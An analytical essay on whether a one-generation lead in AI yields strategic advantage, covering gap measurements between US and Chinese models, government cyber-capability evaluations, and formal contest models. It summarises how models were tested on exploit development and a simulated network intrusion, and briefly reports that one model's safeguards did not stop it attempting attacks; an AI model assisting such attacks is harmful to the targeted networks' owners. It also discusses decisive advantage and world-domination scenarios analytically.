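# Does a Lead of One AI Generation Give a Large Strategic Advantage?

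## What the question is

Governments and companies compete to have the best artificial intelligence, and much of their planning assumes that having it will give them power over their rivals. The Cold War gives a reason to check that assumption. American intelligence agencies were years ahead of the Soviet services in computing, but the Soviet services were often better at recruiting spies, which raises the question of how much the computing lead helped the United States.

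Whether a lead matters depends on what the two sides are contesting. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told Leslie Gelb, a former American assistant secretary of defense, that the West had in effect already won. As Leese (2023) recounts Gelb's memory of the talk, Ogarkov thought Soviet forces could not match American weapons "for a generation or two", because military power now rested on technology and technology rested on computers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts by contrast that recruiting human sources will become more important as AI advances. Both may be right, because better computers can decide a tank battle without helping an officer befriend a cipher clerk.

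### Gap, lag and advantage

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model generation is the step from one leading model to a clearly stronger successor. Developers' version numbers follow these steps only loosely. A release with a new whole number may be a smaller improvement than one with a new decimal, so product names can't establish that one developer is a generation ahead of another.

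A capability gap is the difference in what two AI systems can do. People measure it in test scores, in the odds of solving a task, or in time, as the lag between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that performs equally well. The choice of unit matters because a gap can grow in one unit while staying the same in another. Suppose the best model gains ten points a year on some test and a rival trails by six months, which is five points. If progress then doubles in speed and the rival still trails by six months, the gap grows to ten points. If the rival instead stays five points behind, the lag shrinks to three months.

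A lead can be measured in clock time or in unshared ideas, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that in a period of very fast progress, a lead of four months to three years might be enough to dominate the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of the argument because it had treated a lead in unshared ideas as a lead in clock time. The review illustrates the difference with two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart.

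Strategic advantage is a lasting improvement in an actor's ability to get its way against a rival. For a company, that means customers, prices and contracts. For a state, it is close to what Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, call power, the relative capability to achieve what the state wants in international affairs. They add that generations of analysts have failed to find a universal measure of power, because power depends on the contest. An army that is good at high-intensity war may be poor at fighting insurgents. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, but it still built a navy that could challenge the American one. Analysts therefore have to work out how much strategic advantage a better model has brought separately for each contest.

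The largest advantage in the range is a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A DSA is an ability, so an actor might have one and decline to use it, or try to use it and fail. It is also very hard to attain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a country could win much better terms in negotiations, or become certain to win a great war with heavy losses, and still be unable to impose its values on others without greater losses than it would accept. Mateusz's most extreme example is North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. Nobody has much to gain by subduing the island, as Mateusz partly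 concedes, so the example is weaker evidence about contests that matter to both sides. Most of what states and companies might hope to get from better AI falls well short of a DSA but would still be worth a lot to them.

### From a test score to a changed balance

A better model leads to a strategic advantage only through several steps. The model has to score higher on tests and then do better on real tasks. Somebody has to turn it into a tool that people use, the tool has to help its users win engagements or contracts, and there have to be enough of these wins to change the balance between the rivals. The gap between the rivals can shrink or grow at each step.

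Suppose an intelligence service has a model that scores ten points higher than its rival's on a standard test of reading foreign-language text. On real intercepts, which are full of slang and static, that lead may vanish because both models fail on the same garbled passages, or the better model may be the only one that can read them at all. The service also has to get the model onto a classified network, feed it the right data, train its analysts and decide who may act on what it produces. This work is called absorption, and a service that does it badly can end up behind a rival with a weaker model. A translated message may then reach a commander in time to stop an attack, but it won't help if the commander has no troops nearby. Moving troops is a bottleneck, a part of the job that better AI does not speed up and that limits the gain on the whole. If the warnings keep working, the rival will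 notice and start sending its orders by courier.

In business, too, a small gap in quality can become a large gap in revenue. If a customer gives the whole contract to the best bidder, a product that is two percent better may take all of the revenue.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the early links. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, he says that evaluating a model does not reveal whether products built on it are useful. The slides distinguish inventing a method from making products, and both from the slower stages in which people adopt the products and change their habits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, in which benefits and risks arise only when someone deploys the AI. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet,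 Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. One of them, the former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, compared an armed force that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The length of the chain depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI more to electricity or the combustion engine than to any particular weapon. An engine is of little use to an army until people have designed trucks, built roads and rewritten supply plans, so two armies with the same engine can get very different results. A new bomb takes few steps to get from the laboratory to the battlefield and works about the same for any army that uses it.

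A simple economic model shows how a country can lead in AI technology without leading in output. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Output per person in the model depends on the quality of the technology multiplied by the effective labour per person, both human and artificial. If the leader's technology is twice as good, but the follower has twice as much effective labour per person and the same capital, their output per person is equal, even though a test of their AI systems alone would show the leader far ahead.

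### Size, yield and duration

Arguments about AI leads often fail to separate three questions: how large the gap is, how much advantage it gives while it lasts, and how long it lasts. Answering one does little to answer the others. For example, a large and durable lead in computing gives no advantage in a contest that computing does not affect. A lead of only a few weeks may still be very valuable to someone who needs just one night inside a rival's network.

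How much advantage a lead gives depends on the contest as much as on the contestant. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a game theory paper, calls a race more "decisive" when small leads in performance produce larger probabilities of victory. With the same gap in ability, the better side might win only a little more often than the worse one in a race that is not decisive, but nearly always in a very decisive one.

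How long a lead lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other users. AI can spread through published papers, spies, departing staff, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify) and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Feedback loops might counteract diffusion, as when a company's better AI helps it to build the next one. Sytsma's report uses the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for the case where these loops outweigh diffusion, so that an early lead keeps widening and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. It contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start.

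Bostrom's "decisive" term concerns how much a lead yields at its peak, while Sytsma's concerns whether the lead lasts. A country could have either kind of advantage without the other. Its economy could pull steadily away from a rival's for decades without the country ever being able to dictate to that rival, or it could hold an overwhelming weapon for six months and then lose its monopoly. In the second case, the country could make its advantage last only by using the weapon. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes what that would involve: conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research and then monitoring it forever, or threatening it with annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission.

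### Two kinds of threshold, and the two poles

People who say that a lead could be decisive may mean either of two things. They may mean that there is an absolute threshold, a level of AI that beats anyone below it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the version common in Silicon Valley, in which an AI that reaches a certain level of capability might need only weeks or hours to develop into a superintelligence. On this view, a lead may matter little until the leader crosses the threshold, and is then decisive until the rival crosses it too. Or they may mean that the threshold is relative, so that a lead is decisive once it is large enough, whatever level the two sides have reached.

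Pruet and colleagues give a good example of the relative kind, which is how many decisions ahead an AI system can reliably plan. Some situations contain traps, moves that look attractive at first and turn bad later. Suppose a supply route looks safe for nine decisions and strands an army at the tenth. A side that can plan twelve decisions ahead can lure a side that plans eight ahead onto that route. If both sides then improve by ten, the gap is still four, but both can see the old trap, and the leader gains only if the campaign contains traps that are nineteen to twenty-two decisions deep. So even a steady gap can give a large advantage one year and hardly any the next.

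The distinction affects what the past can teach. If thresholds are relative, then experience with today's gaps is a fair guide to tomorrow's. If there is an absolute threshold and nobody has reached it, a long record of leads that paid little is weak evidence about the lead that matters. (Even an absolute threshold is absolute only against a particular world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and a level that would crush today's armed forces might not crush those of a rival that has spent the meantime improving.)

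At one pole of the debate stands Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which holds that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the dominance doctrine. At the other pole stand Arbel and Tokson, who see a competition with no finish line and "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead", because rivals copy what the leader does. Their view has something in common with what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, on which AI takes over a great deal of human work but gives nobody a military technology that prevails over all others. (The remaining doctrine, extinction, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI,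 in which case it hardly matters who was ahead.)

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aschenbrenner's "months" depend on a rapid intelligence explosion, and without that condition Aschenbrenner writes of a year or more. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other competitive industry, and they allow that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. The two sides differ mostly over how much advantage a lead gives and how long it lasts, and both depend on whether progress will become abrupt. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point more than a decade ago in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. Christiano wrote that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise,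 but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Besides gentle and abrupt improvement, Pruet and colleagues describe a possibility that both sides of the debate tend to overlook. AI could be "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. A lead of one generation could then be very valuable in one kind of contest and almost worthless in another, even between the same two rivals in the same year.

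### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Test scores and release dates help estimate the size of a gap and the length of a lag. They cover the first link of the chain and, where the tests resemble real work, some of the second. Estimating how much strategic advantage the gap gives requires other evidence.

Formal models describe how a gap could lead to an outcome. They can show how steeply the odds of victory rise with each step of lead, or which assumptions make a lead self-reinforcing. Sytsma ran simulations across thousands of combinations of parameters because nobody knows the true values. This is a sensible use of a model because it shows which assumptions lead to dominance and which lead to catch-up, although it cannot establish which assumptions are true.

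Only history provides evidence of whether a technological lead changed the balance between two rivals. But each war and each rivalry happened once, and the side with the better machines usually differed from its enemy in money, geography and allies as well, which makes the effect of the machines hard to isolate. These cases also involved technologies other than AI.

Controlled experiments avoid the first of these difficulties. Researchers can put a stronger and a weaker model into the same negotiation or simulated attack, run it hundreds of times, and attribute the difference in results to the model. But the experiments are less realistic, because the opponent can seldom steal the better model, call in an ally or refuse to take part.

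Observing how hackers, armies, spies and firms use AI is the best source on absorption, because it shows what happens when real organisations adopt the technology. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, since the organisations with the best models often also have the most money and the best staff, and it is difficult to tell how much of their success is due to the model. Intelligence services also publish little about their successes or failures, while companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to publish successes.

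## Measurements of the gap between models

In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). About two weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, estimated in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford measured the gap in scores and CAISI measured it in time.

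### Scores, odds and months

A difference in scores is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends heavily on the choice of test. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI found that both models scored 96 percent on one set of high-school contest mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 led by six points on graduate-level science questions, by 34 points (78 percent against 44) on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and by 39 points on a collection of difficult security puzzles. Someone who saw only the first two tests would think that DeepSeek had nearly caught up.

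CAISI combines such results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time, from the record of who answered what correctly. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This is the same as setting the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), equal to θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker model's on every task. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point lead that gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times the odds.

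Suppose the gap is exactly 400 points. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 1, so it succeeds in ten attempts out of eleven, or 91 percent. The same gap looks very different on harder and easier tasks:

| Weaker model succeeds | Its odds | Ten times those odds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
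| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 990 to 1 | 99.9% |

So a gap is large or small depending on how hard the task is for the two models. It adds 41 percentage points in the middle and less than one at the top. (That last point can still be worth money. The stronger model fails once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a hundred, which a bank that runs the task a million times a day would notice.)

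Average scores can make a large gap between models look small. If a weaker model succeeds 1 percent of the time on half the tasks in a test and 99 percent of the time on the other half, it scores 50 percent. A stronger model with ten times the odds of success on every task scores only about 54.5 percent.

The gap between real models varies by task, so the assumed fixed multiple cannot describe it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, took first place in a human-preference ranking of web-design code, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it solved only about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while The Decoder reported that some American models came close to 90 percent.

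To convert a gap in scores into a lag in months, analysts need to know how fast the leader has improved. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

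Epoch also likens those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which is a rough measure of one model generation. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so the same step is around 460 points on CAISI's scale. The step took OpenAI a little over eight months, but OpenAI released several models in between, and a generation is much smaller if each of them counts as one.

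### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed at first to wipe out the American lead. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might be gone. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot itself published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

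A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the best American models but above GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

The first part of the test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, with partial credit for stages such as crashing the program or gaining the ability to read and write its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

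The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker takes control of the target by gaining the ability to run any program on it. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. Completing only the earlier stages doesn't give an attacker control of the machine, so for an attacker who needs that control, zero against 20 is the more relevant comparison. The result doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can't reach the last stage, since a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. But even at that rate, the best models would succeed about seven times as often.

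For the second part, the testers used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent, so the average number of steps is firmer evidence of a gap.

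UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The simulated network has a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no active defenders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it has been given initial access.

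The comparison also depends on who is using the models. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses the requests.

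### Short tasks and long ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that recent open-weight models match the cyber capability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The estimated gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded novice to those for someone with ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels. But on The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up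 to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did even worse on this network, falling below a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a model that finished one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would succeed at each step about 93 percent of the time. A model that finished seven times in ten would succeed at each step about 99 percent of the time. A gap of six percentage points on each step would therefore become a gap of sixty points on the whole task. In real attacks, a model can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others, but small differences in reliability still accumulate.

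UK AISI is more cautious about the cause, because a stalled attack may mean either that the model lacked the skill for one step or that it could not sustain a plan for so long. UK AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the pattern of the results.

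The longer lag probably matters more for strategic advantage. A spy agency or an army usually wants to complete an entire operation, and a model that is only four months behind on the separate skills may be seven months behind on the operation. UK AISI's estimate also compares open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had recorded. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

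### Why estimates of the US-China lag disagree

General estimates, which cover more than hacking, vary more than the hacking estimates. Epoch AI has the longest record, in which every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. CAISI continued its series with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese company's model lagged less in cyber ability than overall.

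| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Stanford AI Index, in Business Today | Best Chinese and best American model, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |

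The gap between models looks much smaller as a percentage than in months, mainly because of the unit. On Epoch's index in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 and GPT-5.5 Pro about 159. That difference is 5 percent of the leader's score, but more than half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Percentages also depend on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 37 percent below GPT-5.5, but adding a thousand points to every model's score would cut that to 20 percent, even though the models would be the same. The 6 percent in TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and the roughly 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published that October in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, have the same limitations. They are a poor guide to the size of the gap in scores, though they may well show that it is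 shrinking.

Analysts who measure the gap in months do so in different ways. Suppose a leader releases model A in January and the better model B in May, and a follower matches A in June. CAISI counts from the release of A, so it would put the follower five months behind. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the follower's, here the day before B came out, so it would put the follower one month behind. Epoch's test for a match is also lenient, requiring only that the open-weight model come out ahead in at least 5 percent of the statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises Epoch's estimate from four months to six.

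The choice of tests matters at least as much. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used problems that were not public. Public tests favour developers who tune their models to them, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42 percent on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. It matched Opus 4.8 on the public science questions.

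Open-weight models and Chinese models are also different groups. Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half its estimate for Chinese models over nearly the same period. American companies such as Meta and OpenAI also released open-weight models, which helped keep that lag short.

A reasonable estimate of the overall lag in mid-2026 is six to eight months. This agrees with CAISI's two evaluations and with the view of Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), gave a median guess of six months and added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's data support this remark. Epoch estimates that progress at the frontier became about 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a lag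 of seven months today covers as much progress as a lag of about thirteen months did before then.

None of these figures shows how long China would take to catch up if American companies slowed down. *How many months are Chinese models behind* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the lag reflects both what Chinese companies can do by themselves and what they gain from American chips and from distilling American models. A follower that depends on the leader in this way might stay six months behind for years without being able to overtake it, and might fall further behind if the leader cut it off. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

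### Turnover at the top

A follower's position gets steadily worse between its releases. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The model was as good as before, so measurements on its release day and two months later would give very different impressions of the same company.

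The American companies overtake one another just as quickly. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, scoring nine points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which entered the index in third place.

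First place therefore passed from one company to another within three weeks. This matters much more to the companies than to the United States. An American agency that can buy from all three doesn't lose its lead over China when Google falls behind Anthropic, although it may have to switch suppliers, which takes time. A company that markets its model as the best has to expect a competitor to overtake it before a large customer finishes its purchasing process.

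### Real work and unreleased models

Two models can score about the same on a benchmark index and still differ a lot in usefulness. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six fully met the standard on any task. On the research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings.

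Benchmarks seldom test how well a model judges which findings matter, because a computer has to be able to check the answers. Epoch's result is a reason not to assume that models with equal scores are equally valuable, but it comes from one organisation and covers a few kinds of task, graded by people with their own preferences. Another employer might find the gap smaller or reversed.

All these measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap partly for this reason, since the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), one commenter put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6, from April, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Someone replied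 that Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model internally in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and that the true gap was about six months.

The hidden part of the gap may have grown since then. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers might also be holding models back, so outsiders can't tell how large the full gap is. An unreleased model can't win customers, and rivals can't distill it through a public service, but its owner can use it for research, and a government with special access could use it for intelligence work. A company or country could therefore have a large lead that doesn't appear in public rankings, or lose one without its rivals noticing.

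## Formal models of how an edge becomes a win

The advantage from a fixed lead in AI depends on how the contest turns strength into results, and it differs considerably across five simple models. All five start from strength in the contest itself, which is several steps removed from a test score.

### Contests with an element of luck

Economists use a formula called a contest success function to work out each side's chance of winning from the strengths of both. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied how people compete for political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to battles, lawsuits and election campaigns as well. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first side wins with probability

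p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A side with twice its rival's strength wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1, and 94 percent if m is 4. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, treat m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely chance, and when m is extremely high, the stronger side always wins, however small its edge.

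Repetition makes a contest more decisive. If the stronger side has a two-in-three chance of winning each round, it wins a majority of eleven independent rounds about 88 percent of the time. A trading firm that makes thousands of small bets can therefore profit reliably from an edge that would hardly help a general who fights one battle. Winning a round may also make a side stronger in the next, which is why Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, expects one side to dominate in the long run unless the contest is fairly indecisive.

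Tullock's formula also fits a search in which each side makes many attempts and only the best one counts, as when two laboratories look for the same drug. The side that makes two thirds of the attempts has a two-thirds chance of making the best one. If doubling a model's ability lets its owner make four times as many attempts, then m is 2, and a side whose model is twice as able as its rival's has an 80 percent chance of winning.

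A good position can outweigh a lead. Jia and Skaperdas give a version of the formula for contests that favour one side, such as a defender behind fortifications. If the position makes the defender's forces count three times as much and m is 1, an attacker with twice the strength wins only 40 percent of the time.

Hirshleifer also proposes an alternative in which the difference between the two strengths matters instead of their ratio:

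p = 1 / (1 + e^−k(x − y)).

Hirshleifer's formula gives the same curve that CAISI uses to predict whether a model will solve a task, and k, like m, sets how much an advantage raises the chance of winning. The choice of formula matters a lot when both sides improve and the gap between them stays the same. If a leader at 120 and a follower at 100 later reach 220 and 200, the leader's chance of winning falls from 55 percent to 52 under Tullock's formula, which uses the ratio between the two sides (with m at 1). It stays at 69 percent under Hirshleifer's, which uses the difference (with k at 0.04). Hirshleifer expects the ratio to matter more on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference to matter more where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

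When a contest depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, giving up can make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two equally capable sides compete for a prize that one values at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it less does best by making no effort, and still gets about 7 percent of the prize. How much each side wants to win can therefore matter as much as which side has the better tools.

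Nobody knows the value of m for contests between rivals that use AI, and the evidence is thin even for ordinary war. Jia and Skaperdas found very few attempts to estimate these functions from data. The main collection of battle records covers 1600 to 1989, but its engagements were small and usually lasted a day or less, so it can't show how decisive a whole war is.

### Bottlenecks

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps little if the rest stays slow. According to what is now called Amdahl's law, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

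1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If AI does 30 percent of the work on a new weapon, and does it ten times faster than people did, the whole project goes 1.37 times faster. An AI that is twice as fast again only raises that to 1.40, so a rival that is stuck with the slower AI finishes about 2 percent later.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 20 times faster | Infinitely fast AI |
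|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 10.3 | 20 |

The value of a new generation therefore depends on whether it does the previous generation's tasks faster or takes on new ones. Raising AI's share of the work from 30 to 60 percent helps more than any increase in speed at 30 percent. When AI does 95 percent of the work, doubling its speed makes the whole project about 50 percent faster. A lead that gives little advantage while people do most of the work could become valuable once AI does nearly all of it.

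The political scientist James Fearon describes the slow parts of military work in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.) An AI might produce a brilliant design for drone swarms, but somebody still has to build the factories and settle many small production questions. The armed forces then have to make many more decisions to use the drones well. The people involved disagree about these decisions, and many keep useful information to themselves. Fearon suspects that the most important military gains will go to whoever makes their arms industry radically more efficient, which probably depends more on society and government than on AI.

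### Long chains of steps

Bottlenecks shrink the effect of a lead, but long chains of steps can magnify it. If a task succeeds only when all n of its steps do, and each step succeeds with probability r, the task succeeds with probability rⁿ. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Over that many steps, a model that is 99 percent reliable at each step would succeed 72 percent of the time, while one that is 95 percent reliable would succeed 19 percent of the time.

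The gap between these two models is widest on tasks of around 40 steps. On very short tasks both usually succeed, and on a task of 500 steps both almost always fail. The more reliable model can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and the other a task of 13 or 14, so making a fifth as many errors lets a model handle tasks five times as long.

These figures assume that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If each model can detect its failures and retry each failed step once, the success rates over 32 steps rise to 99.7 and 92 percent, and the gap shrinks from 53 points to about seven. A programmer can usually fix a failed program and run it again, but a spy who tries to recruit the wrong person or a hacker who sets off an alarm often gets no second chance. Human checkers also narrow the gap, because the weaker model makes more errors for them to catch. The formula doesn't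 apply to a model that lacks the skill for one of the steps.

### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. According to *Drones and the changing character of war*, an article from the US Army War College, a force twice as large was twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery, but four times as deadly with them.

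In Lanchester's square law, each side loses units at a rate that depends on the number of enemy units and on their quality, meaning how many opponents each one destroys in a given time. It follows that the strength of a force is

quality × number².

Numbers count twice because a force twice as large fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Better quality only makes the shots more effective. Doubling the size of a force therefore offsets a fourfold edge in quality. A hundred drones, each four times as good as the enemy's, have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000, which equals the strength of 200 enemy drones (200²). If the enemy sends 250, it destroys all hundred and has 150 left.

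This makes the law popular with people who favour cheap weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, an account of a RAND report, describes a swarm of 950 simple drones that beats better ones "every time". McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, reports that writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the square law to argue for winning with large drone swarms.

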